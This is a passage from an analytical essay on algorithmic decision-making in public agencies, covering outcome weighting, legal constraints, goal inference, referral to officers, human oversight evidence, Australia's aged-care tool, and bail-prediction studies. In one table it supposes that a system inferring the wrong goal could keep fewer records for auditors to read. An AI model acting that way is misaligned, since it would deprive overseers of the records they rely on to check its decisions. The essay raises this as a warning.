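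The best approach for a public agency seems to be to keep Coglianese and Lai's comparison but put the burden of proof on the agency, as Wang, Kapoor and colleagues do. The agency has the files and the power to run trials, which a refused applicant lacks. Trials are also feasible. In education, Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. They also cite a study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts, which found weak effects or none. Both programmes used data to identify students who needed help, so an agency can't infer from the success of one that another will work.

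## Designs that combine official judgment with outcome data

A middle position is for officials to decide which results matter and how much, and for a machine to estimate how far each possible decision would achieve them. Officials set the priorities because a good trial can measure how much a grant lowers an applicant's risk of eviction, but not whether preventing an eviction matters more than getting someone into work. With this design, the agency doesn't need a single target that captures everything it values, or an archive of good decisions to copy.

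Psychology gives this division some support. Dawes (1979) argues in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that people, and especially experts, are much better at choosing and recording relevant information than at combining it. He cites a 1972 study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors recorded particular features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical model that combined the recorded features did.

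But that study could check forecasts against actual survival time, whereas no later event will show whether a third child should count for more than a month of job applications. The study is a good reason to let a machine combine facts into a forecast, but a much weaker reason to let it decide how much weight the forecast should get.

### How Denver chose a police bullet

The best-known example of the division comes from a 1974 dispute over police ammunition in Denver. The police department wanted to replace its round-nosed handgun bullet, which officers said too often left a wounded person able to shoot back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. Supporters said it flattened on impact, so it would stop people more reliably, penetrate less and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and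 caused far worse injuries. The city held public hearings, and each side found ballistics experts to support it.

The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman thought that the two sides were mixing up different questions. People argued for or against particular bullets, so policymakers were acting as amateur ballistics experts and ballistics experts were acting as policymakers. According to Dawes, Hammond and Adelman began by finding out from the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. This produced three dimensions:

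- stopping effectiveness, meaning the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire
- the probability of serious injury
- the probability of harm to bystanders

Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each dimension, without saying which bullet the city should buy. Ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, because both depend heavily on how far a bullet penetrates. Stopping effectiveness depends more on the width of the entry wound. A bullet could therefore be good at stopping people without being unusually lethal, which the public argument had obscured.

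The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting the three dimensions equally. Compared with the bullet the police were using, the one with the best combined rating was more effective at stopping people and less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the chief had recommended. The City Council and all the other parties accepted it, and the police began using it.

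The case shows how useful it can be to separate the questions, but the weights mattered less than it seems. Dawes mentions in a footnote that only eight bullets were "undominated", meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both stopping effectiveness and harm and better on one of them. Any weighting would have picked one of those eight. Similarly, before agreeing on any weights, an agency can discard every policy that some alternative beats on all the results it cares about.

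Equal weights weren't neutral either, because two of the three dimensions measured nearly the same harm. Harm therefore got about two-thirds of the total weight and stopping effectiveness one-third. A committee that treated harm as a single dimension would have given each half the weight, and might have chosen a different one of the eight bullets.

Denver also had an easier problem than a benefits office does. It made one choice for the whole city and found a bullet that was better for both sides than the old one. An agency with 500 grants and more than 500 applicants has to turn some of them down, whatever it does.

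### Weights from officials and predictions from a model

To apply Denver's method to the hardship grant, officials would choose several results and give each a weight. A model would estimate how much a grant would change each result for a particular applicant:

> score(x) = Σₖ wₖ · Δₖ(x)

Here wₖ is the weight that officials give to result k, and Δₖ(x) is the predicted effect of a grant on that result for applicant x. The model may use only inputs that the statute permits. The example below uses the earlier weights (0.5 for being housed a year later, 0.3 for being in work and 0.2 for the children's school attendance) to compare the woman nursing her father with the electrician who needs train fares. Predicted effects are in percentage points.

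| Result | Weight | Effect for the woman | Weighted | Effect for the electrician | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housed | 0.5 | 30 | 15.0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| In work | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 40 | 12.0 |
| Children attending school | 0.2 | 20 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| **Score** | | | **19.6** | | **14.5** |

She gets the grant. If officials swapped the weights for housing and work, she would score 14.0 and he would score 21.5. If the weight for school stays at 0.2, he outranks her once the weight for housing falls below about 0.42. Officials can see this before approving the weights, and can change them later without retraining the model. If the decisions look wrong, the agency can check whether a weight or a prediction is at fault.

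The scores can be useful even if officials don't get the weights exactly right. Dawes gives the example of two unrelated measures, X and Y. The score X + 2Y has a correlation of 0.80 with the score 2X + Y, even though the weights are reversed. Most applicants would keep a similar place in the ranking, but a small change can decide whether those near the cut-off get a grant.

Errors in the predictions can matter just as much. If a grant would improve the woman's chance of staying housed by 15 points instead of the predicted 30, her true score is 12.1 and the electrician should have come first. Estimating such effects for individuals requires either trials or strong assumptions about old files, and the estimates will often be rough.

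Officials can also misjudge the weights if they don't look at how much each result varies. If a grant can improve housing by 0 to 40 points but never improves school attendance by more than 5, attendance will hardly affect the ranking, even if its weight sounds substantial. Dawes gives a related warning that adding measures on different scales makes no sense unless someone standardises them first.

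The formula doesn't include past conduct such as "efforts to find work". An officer would have to rate that conduct, and the agency would add the rating to the score with a separate weight. Officials who dislike rating conduct numerically may still prefer it to deciding by intuition. In 1970 Dawes suggested that a University of Oregon committee use a points system based on merit and need to allocate cuts in fellowships. He was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it had concluded that it couldn't defend making the cuts by intuition.

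### Optimizing within legal limits

An agency could instead keep a measured target and have the system find the decision rule with the best expected result among those that meet certain conditions. For the hardship grant, the conditions might be that awards stay within the budget, nationality has no effect on anyone's score, and an extra dependant never lowers a score.

With weights, a large enough gain in employment can make up for a loss in anything else. A legal condition rules out that trade-off, so no gain in employment would justify scoring an applicant by nationality. This fits how the law treats forbidden considerations. The condition about dependants would likewise stop an employment model from marking parents down.

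Conditions are less good at making a system give a factor substantial weight. A rule that an extra child must never lower a score still allows the extra child to make no difference. If the agency requires some increase, an optimizer will choose the smallest one allowed whenever a larger one wouldn't improve the target outcome. The agency can set a substantial minimum, but then it is choosing weights again.

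The agency also has to deal with stand-ins for nationality. It can't remove them all, because the statute requires the officer to consider some of them, probably including income. Suppose grants improve the chance of staying housed by 20 percentage points for citizens but only 10 for foreign nationals, because some landlords turn foreign nationals away. The length of an applicant's UK address history doesn't itself change how much a grant helps, but 80% of applicants with a short history are foreign nationals, compared with 20% of those with a long one.

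A model without data on nationality will predict an effect of 12 points for people with short address histories (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20) and 18 points for people with long ones. The model is using address history as a substitute for nationality, which disadvantages everyone with a short history, including citizens.

A better method is to include nationality during training, so that the model attributes the 10-point difference to nationality and none of it to address history. When scoring applicants, the agency then enters the same nationality value for all of them. If half the applicants are citizens and the agency enters the average value, everyone in this example gets 15 points.

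This method works cleanly only if nationality changes the result by the same amount for everyone. If landlords' prejudice matters more for poorer tenants, for example, the model has to account for that, and the choice of common value starts to affect the ranking. The agency also has to hold data on nationality to remove its effect, so its lawyers should check that the statute forbidding the use of nationality to decide cases still allows its use in building a fair model. The method deliberately gives up some accuracy, because grants do help foreign nationals less in this example, but a legislature that forbids officers to consider nationality has presumably accepted that loss.

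A list of conditions also covers only the problems someone thought of. An agency might forbid needless requests for documents but forget to forbid slow replies, which discourage applicants just as much.

### Inferring the official's goal

Officials may find it hard to state their weights. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a score that would explain their past decisions. The agency can then build a system that optimizes for that score.

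For a single decision, the calculation is fairly simple. Let R(x) be how much better the official considers granting application x than refusing it. A common assumption is that officials usually choose what they consider better but sometimes slip:

> P(grant | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·R(x)))

The number β measures how consistently the official follows the goal. If β·R(x) is 0, the official is equally likely to grant or refuse, and if it is 2, the chance of a grant is about 88%. The computer adjusts the weights of income, children and other factors in R until the formula assigns high probabilities to the decisions in the archive.

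Up to this point the method is much like copying verdicts, but the system can then combine the inferred goal with better forecasts and new actions. For example, if officers seem to have been paying rent arrears to keep families housed, the system might find that paying the landlord directly prevents more evictions, which a system that copied the officers would never suggest.

Many goals are consistent with the same decisions. In the formula above, β and R can't be estimated separately because only their product affects the probabilities. An official with strong views who is often careless can leave the same records as a careful official with mild views. A goal that values every result equally also fits any archive trivially, because it makes no decision a mistake.

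A more serious difficulty is that decisions depend on what officials believe as well as what they want. Suppose officers have nearly always refused small grants to people with debts above £20,000, and new research finds that such grants often do save the tenancy. At least three explanations fit the old files:

| What officers wanted | What they believed | What a system with accurate forecasts would do |
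|---|---|---|
| To favour people who avoid debt | Large debts show poor character | Keep refusing |
| To keep people housed | A small grant could not save the tenancy | Start granting |
| To avoid criticism from auditors | Auditors object to paying people in debt | Keep refusing, and perhaps keep fewer records for auditors to read |

More files of the same kind won't show which of the three explanations is correct, because all three predict the same refusals. If the system had only copied officers' verdicts, the damage would have been limited to unjustified refusals. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal can also do things no officer ever did.

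The agency can narrow down the possible goals by asking officers about cases where those goals would lead to different decisions, such as whether they would pay an indebted tenant if they knew the payment would prevent an eviction. It can also restrict the search to goals that the statute permits. Training on officers' approval of proposed actions is another way to avoid guessing their goals. Even a perfect method of inferring goals would recover only the officers' own goal, which may differ from the one the legislature gave them, so somebody would still have to compare the two. Inferring goals may be most useful for showing managers what their officers seem to be pursuing before anyone automates it.

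### Referring unusual cases to a person

If several plausible goals lead to the same decision, it matters less which goal is right. If they lead to different decisions, the system could pass the file to an officer. It could do the same when its prediction is uncertain, when the file is unlike those it learned from, or when the applicant has written something that no data field captures.

The agency needs a rule for deciding when a file is worth an officer's time. A simple version is:

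> refer the file if L · (p_machine − p_officer) > c

L is the harm from a wrong decision, in pounds, c is the cost of the officer's time, and the two probabilities are the chances that the machine and the officer would get this file wrong. Suppose a wrong decision does £2,000 of harm and half an hour of an officer's time costs £25. Referral is then worthwhile if the machine is at least 1.25 percentage points more likely to be wrong than the officer. Many designs base referral only on the machine's uncertainty, but a file that is hard for the machine may be just as hard for the officer.

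A system can also be wrong when its confidence is high. On the recorded facts, the file of the woman nursing her father may look like hundreds of ordinary refusals. In that case, the system would refer her case only if she had a place to explain her circumstances and it was designed to stop when she did.

One solution is to automate only the decisions that favour the applicant. Canada's visitor-visa tool comes close to this by approving eligibility in straightforward applications and leaving the other files to officers. Automating rejections is riskier. Dawes knew of four universities that used a formula to screen out applicants below a cut-off and had people judge the rest. An applicant with a low score and an unusual history would not normally have reached a person.

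Dawes also raises an ethical problem with exceptions. If a committee admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it rejects someone with a higher score who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. Exceptions under a fixed grant budget have the same effect. Referral gives individual attention to applicants whose circumstances the system detected, partly at the expense of those whose circumstances it missed. The agency can estimate how many applicants the system misses by regularly giving officers a random sample of files classified as routine, without showing them the machine's decision.

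### Whether judgment divides so neatly

All these designs assume that someone can separate facts from judgments. In the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, factual labels usually implied more violations than direct judgments did, which casts some doubt on this assumption.

*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) supports the same conclusion. The researchers spent eight months at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest that served about 900 families, attending 55 meetings and interviewing 20 people. In their framework, a caseworker's discretion combines professional expertise, value judgments and rules of thumb. They also point out that public agencies define outcomes poorly and inconsistently, and that a person's situation can stabilise and collapse several times. Whether a grant "worked" can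 depend on which month somebody checks, so even the supposedly factual question given to the AI involves a choice about when to measure.

The best reply is that the division doesn't have to be perfect. An official can approve an exact definition of each outcome to be predicted, such as "living in the same home or a better one twelve months later". An officer can still decide questions that mix fact and value, such as whether the woman could reasonably have looked for work while nursing her father.

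American disability benefits already work partly like this. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-step test whose last step is to decide whether the claimant could do any other work that exists in significant numbers. For that step, the Social Security Administration's Grid Rules direct an answer based on factors such as the claimant's age, education, past work and remaining capacity. These rules settle general questions about jobs, which makes decisions more consistent and reduces the need for expert witnesses. But somebody still has to judge what an individual claimant with chronic pain can do.

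Another objection is that weights fixed in advance may fetter an official's discretion. The usual legal answer is to treat the weights as a policy and give an official real power to depart from it, but departures can undo the policy. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) studies a scheme, modelled on employment services, in which policymakers choose an algorithm to serve weighted social goals and frontline staff make the final decisions. If staff can override the algorithm freely, the policymakers don't control which goals the scheme serves. In an experiment on a standard machine-learning dataset, staff could have a significant effect even when they could change only a limited number of recommendations.

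Limiting how many recommendations staff can change may not help much. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 500 grants, and staff may change 3% of the recommendations. They can make 300 changes, which is enough to refuse 150 recommended applicants and fund 150 others. Staff could therefore replace 30% of the people who get the money.

Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest choosing an algorithm that would still do reasonably well under the worst overrides staff might make. They also want staff to know the policymakers' goals, because a caseworker who thinks the only aim is to get people into work quickly can't support a policy of helping some groups gain qualifications. Telling staff the goals seems right, though it won't settle a real disagreement. When an officer overrides a weight because she thinks it is unjust, the agency needs to know, because she may be correct.

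### How well people check machines

Many governments rely on human reviewers to correct the system's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people can't reliably do what these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make agencies too comfortable adopting poor algorithms.

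People who review an algorithm's output sometimes trust it too much and sometimes override it when they shouldn't. Police officers in London judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. American judges often reject the advice of risk assessment tools, usually to detain someone the tool recommended releasing. They have also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green reports an exception in Allegheny County, where an evaluation found that child-welfare staff were able to override many of the screening tool's errors.

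Part of the problem may be incentives. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, present a mathematical model of a person who works alongside an AI and decides how much effort to make. When the AI has the final say, the person's effort pays off only if the AI fails to find an answer, so a better AI makes effort less worthwhile. In a simple version of the model, where the person and the organisation want the same result, the figures are:

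| Chance that the AI finds the answer | Chance that the person finds it | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 91% |

The model's exact figures don't matter, because it generously assumes that an unaided person would always find the answer. The important result is that a person using a mediocre AI can do worse than a person working alone. The economists conclude that an organisation might sometimes prefer a less reliable AI to keep its staff alert, but that choice would be difficult to explain to an applicant who was refused.

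This problem should be less severe with referral than with routine checking. In the model, the person chooses how hard to work before learning whether the AI has an answer, whereas an officer who receives only the files the system couldn't decide knows that nobody else will decide them. But Green cites older research suggesting that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and erode people's skills. For example, an officer who never sees ordinary applications may become worse at recognising unusual ones.

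Agencies can test their reviewers by inserting files with recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. They can also have software check people's work. At the Social Security Administration, people draft disability decisions and software checks the drafts for roughly 30 quality issues, according to Glaze and colleagues. The agency's appeals office had found that nearly all errors were inadvertent, often because adjudicators had taken shortcuts that usually gave an acceptable result. Software is good at detecting skipped steps, and the official who reads the warning has already thought about the case.

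Green proposes moving much of the scrutiny to before an agency uses an algorithm. The agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. It could not use the algorithm until this justification had passed a public review. This is more demanding than adding a reviewer, but the agency would only have to do it once for each system, rather than relying on every officer to stay alert.

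### Australia's aged-care assessments

Australia's aged-care system strictly divides the work between people and software. Assessors interview older people and record the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, which combines 11 validated tools. One algorithm then sets the person's funding level and another sets their priority. Experts chose the scores, so people decide what counts and record the facts while software combines them, which is close to the arrangement Dawes recommends.

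Before the 2024–25 budget, the government also decided to remove the assessors' power to override the result, and the change took effect on 1 November 2025, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. At a Senate inquiry, independent senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they couldn't override the algorithm and it didn't use their qualitative input. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm, Open Forum reports. An error of one funding level can change funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

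The system also lacks good evidence about results, which is the main advantage of the middle position. The health department cites 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the funding algorithm. According to EconoTimes, the Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Aged Care Guide cites evidence given at Senate estimates that nobody trialled the algorithm itself before the rollout. These accounts are compatible, because testing whether assessors can use the questions doesn't test whether the resulting funding level gives someone enough help.

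The Ombudsman wants legislation that would let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department has so far preferred a narrower route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 a Senate committee also called for a law allowing assessors to override the algorithm.

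Restoring the override is a good idea, but the evidence on judges suggests that overrides can introduce new inconsistencies. The department should therefore record each override, the assessor's reasons and what happens to the person afterwards. Assessors should also record when they disagree with a score but don't override it. If people whose assessors wanted a higher level keep ending up in hospital, the department will have evidence that the scores are too low and can correct them for everyone.

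## How officials, models of officials and outcome-trained models compare

A fair test of which decides better would give the same cases to an official, a model trained to copy that official and a model trained on outcomes, then check all three against a later outcome. Better records of Australia's aged-care assessments would allow part of such a test. Psychologists ran complete tests decades ago, on tasks such as psychiatric diagnosis, and economists have since attempted something similar with bail. Experiments with language models mostly check whether the decision followed the law instead, and a system can do well by that standard but badly when judged by outcomes, or the reverse.

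### Clinicians and the formulas that copied them

Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. They based the ratings on 11 personality-test scores per patient, without meeting the patients. Goldberg compared the ratings with the patients' actual diagnoses as psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he also calculated the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that psychologist's own ratings. This sum was a simple model of the official, in this case the psychologist, and he built it without using the diagnoses.

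Dawes later compared these results with those of similar studies. The figures below are correlations with the true answer, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The last column gives the correlations for formulas fitted to outcomes and tested on new cases.

| Prediction | People | Models of those people | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
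| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students, predicted by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

In every row, the models did better than the people they copied. This is surprising because the models' only information about outcomes came from those people's judgments.

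Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired, bored or distracted may rate the same profile differently on two days, and the random part of the rating can only make it less accurate. A formula always gives the same answer to the same profile. He makes this precise with an equation that splits a person's accuracy into parts:

> person's accuracy = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + insight the formula misses
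>
> model's accuracy = G · Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, G measures how closely the psychologist's implicit weighted sum agrees with the best one, and Rₛ measures how closely the psychologist's ratings follow that implicit sum. For the typical psychologist, Rₑ was 0.46, G was 0.68 and Rₛ was 0.77. The model's accuracy was therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. Multiplying by 0.77 gives 0.24, and the last term in the first line adds about 0.05, which gives roughly the 0.28 in the table. The psychologists did sometimes notice something real that a weighted sum can't express, but this raised their accuracy by less than their inconsistency lowered it.

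Averaging several people's answers also removes random error. The average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.33 for a model of that average, so a panel can be consistent without a model. But an agency can't put 29 officers on every hardship claim, and Goldberg suggests that a model of the panel might be a good substitute where the panel itself would cost too much.

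The column for random weights is the main evidence against the idea that a model of an official extracts the official's wisdom and removes the effect of bad days. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan generated 10,000 formulas for each task. They fixed only the direction of each input, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour, and chose its weight at random. On average, these formulas did about as well as the models of people in the psychiatric study, and better in the other three rows. If the experts' weights had contained much wisdom, random weights should have done worse.

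This fits Dawes's view that people are better at choosing facts than at combining them. For the hardship grant, the statute already lists the main facts, and which way each one counts is fairly obvious. If the psychological results held here too, an agency could put income, dependants and job search on a common scale, add them up, and predict need about as well as a model trained on 40,000 old files. It would still be worth checking whether the officers had noticed something important that the statute leaves out, such as debts.

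Equal weights beat the outcome-fitted weights in three of the four rows. Dawes says a fitted formula needs at least 15 or 20 past cases per input to reliably beat equal weights, because with fewer it fits chance patterns in the data. The study of grades had 90 students and ten inputs. The outcome-fitted formula won clearly in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 inputs, though its correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in diagnoses.

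Later research suggests that the advantage of copying is real but often small. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from predicting hail to choosing life insurance salesmen. Psychologists use "bootstrapping" to mean replacing a person with a model of that person. The model was more accurate than the person in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices, mostly students, but only 0.03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. Correcting for measurement errors, which was possible only for some of the studies, raised the overall gain to 0.23.

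The expert figure is the relevant one for a benefits office with experienced staff, so the agency has little reason to expect much from a model of them. Modeling also can't make worthless judgment useful. The analysis includes the doctors whose overall ratings of Hodgkin's disease didn't predict survival, and replacing them with models of themselves changed the correlation with survival by −0.01.

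Dawes knew of one published exception, in which the models did slightly worse than the people they copied. In that study, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their models about 72%. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some badly skewed inputs, and 72% of the models then beat their officers. Classifying the firms by their ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right for 80% of them. Before an agency decides between copying its officers and optimizing an outcome, it should probably test how well one or two obvious facts predict that outcome.

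Most of these studies gave people written profiles, so nobody could use what they might have learned in an interview. The studies also tested forecasts. Their results cast doubt on officials' ability to weigh several facts in their heads, but don't establish that an official's job is to forecast.

### Bail in New York

Judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In the New York City cases that Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the law more or less required judges to base that decision on a forecast of what the defendant would do if released. This makes bail much closer to the psychologists' tasks than sentencing or awarding a hardship grant. The researchers trained an algorithm on past cases to predict the risk, then simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release.

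Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because outcomes, or labels, exist only for people the judges selected for release. Suppose 200 defendants look identical in the court's data, but half arrive with relatives who promise to bring them back for trial. The judge releases those 100 and jails the rest. Ten of the released defendants miss their court date. A researcher who assumed that the jailed defendants carried the same 10% risk would conclude that the judge had jailed 100 people for no reason. If their real risk was 40%, the judge was right, and an algorithm trained on the released defendants would underestimate the risk for everyone without such relatives.

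Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Because assignment is close to random, the two groups of 100 should be similar. The algorithm can pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and the researchers know how many of the remaining 80 missed court. If that number is lower than among the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose its extra ten better than the strict judge did.

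This comparison can test the effect of jailing more people, but not the effect of releasing people whom even the lenient judges jailed. For those defendants, the researchers had to try a range of assumptions about what the judges had seen, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges.

In simulations, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.8% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 42.0% fewer people with the same amount of crime. (The 2018 journal version gives 24.7% and 41.9%.) It could have achieved such gains while reducing the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The main measure of "crime" was failure to appear in court, but the researchers also found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime.

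Judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a predicted risk of 48%, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. They also seem to have paid too much attention to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk defendants arrested for something minor and jail low-risk defendants facing a serious charge. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would have released.

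Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and this model of the judges did better at reducing crime than the judges did. Goldberg's result therefore seems to hold for real decisions with serious consequences, and the explanation is similar. The judges reacted to noise as if it were information, and a model fitted to thousands of their decisions averages much of it out.

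Judges may have had goals besides a low crime rate, such as keeping a parent in work. The researchers tested some possibilities of this kind and still found gains. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report a 2024 study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who used the same data but assumed less about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, meaning mistakes that no reasonable preference between jailing too many people and jailing too few could explain.

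Rambachan then simulated two ways of using an algorithm. Replacing judges' decisions only where they made systematic mistakes was better than leaving every decision to them. Replacing every decision had ambiguous results, because they depended on how bad one considers an unnecessary night in jail compared with a missed court date, which can't be settled by forecasting better. This is a good argument for an agency to find the kinds of case its officers consistently get wrong and automate those first.

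The bail studies are probably the best evidence for outcome optimization in any official decision, but their setting was unusually favourable. The law specified what to predict, the archive was large, and cases were assigned to judges at random. A hardship agency would have the archive, but its statute doesn't specify an outcome, and its officers may not be assigned files at random. The results also don't answer Narayanan's objection to jailing people for crimes they might commit.

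### Algorithms in working courts

In a simulation, the algorithm's recommendation becomes the decision. In real courts, a judge reads the recommendation and then decides, and the tool is usually much simpler than the one Kleinberg and colleagues built. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one risk tool in use that relied on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most of the others add up points for things like age and criminal record.

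These tools predict moderately well. A common measure of accuracy is how often a tool gives a higher score to a person who went on to reoffend or miss court than to a person who didn't. Guessing would achieve 50%. One review of six American pretrial tools found rates between 64% and 73%.

In laboratory experiments, ordinary people given the same facts as an algorithm sometimes predicted as accurately as it did and sometimes did worse. In the experiment where they did best, they learned after each prediction whether they had been right, feedback that judges rarely get.

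The best test so far is a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases, which randomised whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation. Judges who saw the recommendation followed it about 70% of the time, but they didn't make significantly fewer or more mistakes about who would reoffend than judges who didn't see it. A related analysis found that following the tool's recommendations alone would have been worse than the judges' unaided decisions, because it would have imposed cash bail on too many people who didn't need it. Kleinberg's result therefore doesn't apply to every tool a court might buy.

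Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithms have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they find little sign that judges defer to the software too much. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence shrank over time. This is somewhat reassuring about the "judgmental atrophy" that Lord Sales worries about, but American judges are unusually independent and used to having the final say. A benefits officer with forty files a day and a manager who tracks her overrides might behave quite differently.

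Some judges do better than the algorithm when they override it. In another study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Angelova and colleagues (2025) examined overrides by 62 judges and checked the case reports for information the algorithm lacked. The judges who outperformed the algorithm were more cautious about aggravating circumstances and violent charges. Those who underperformed it jailed more people with out-of-state addresses, though such an address does little to predict misconduct before trial. When the researchers gave a model the extra information, it became better at predicting the stronger judges' decisions and worse at predicting the weaker judges' decisions.

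The sample is small, but the finding matters for copying officials, because an average over all 62 judges would mix the useful habit with the useless one. An agency needs outcome data to find out which officers' overrides turn out well and to learn from those officers in particular.

It would also have to decide which officer's rules to copy, because officials can be fairly predictable as individuals and still disagree. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail hearings before 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates decided whether to release someone on a personal bond, which requires no money up front, or to demand a secured one. For 17 of the 21, the researchers found a short series of yes-or-no questions, about matters such as age and previous warrants, that reproduced at least 85% of the magistrate's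 decisions.

That figure is inflated because the researchers first removed the cases that no good model could explain, about 18% of the total. Before the removal, the best models matched roughly 60% to 99% of decisions, depending on the magistrate.

The removed cases are the most interesting part of the study. The researchers read the records of 100 of them, and every one involved an error on a form, information from outside the county, or details that the data didn't contain. In one pair of cases the charge was the same, assault on a family member, and the magistrate released one defendant and not the other because the second attack was much more violent. Goldberg's method would treat a departure like this as inconsistency and smooth it away. Here it was a sensible distinction, and a model trained on the court's database would have lost it. (Finding a good reason in the file doesn't prove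 that the reason determined the decision, but it does make caprice less likely.)

The magistrates often disagreed with each other. When the researchers matched similar cases, the outcome was the same 76% of the time if the same magistrate heard both, but only about 55% of the time if different magistrates did. Models of two of the magistrates disagreed about 94% of the defendants aged 24 or younger. Facts missing from the data may explain some of this disagreement, as they did in the removed cases, but it's hard to believe they explain all of it, because the relevance of a defendant's age doesn't depend on which magistrate is on duty.

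A single model would end the variation between magistrates, whether it copied one of them, copied all of them or predicted who would turn up for trial. Consistency is therefore a benefit of automation that doesn't favour one approach over another.

### Language models and federal judges

Researchers have also tested language models against judges on questions where the standard is the law and no later event shows who was right. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

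The judges' decisions depended strongly on sympathy and hardly at all on precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, and none of the prompts Posner and Saran tried made it behave more like the judges. The researchers who ran the original experiment had also run it with 91 students from elite American law schools. Like GPT-4o, the students followed the law and ignored sympathy (Spamann and Klöhn 2024, *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*).

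Spamann and Klöhn's original paper, *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016), says that the experiment deliberately used a weak precedent. A judge who gives little weight to such a precedent may be exercising ordinary legal judgment. The influence of sympathy is harder to excuse, because the defendant's personal characteristics were legally irrelevant. However, the experiment had only about eight judges for each version of the case, so the result needed repeating.

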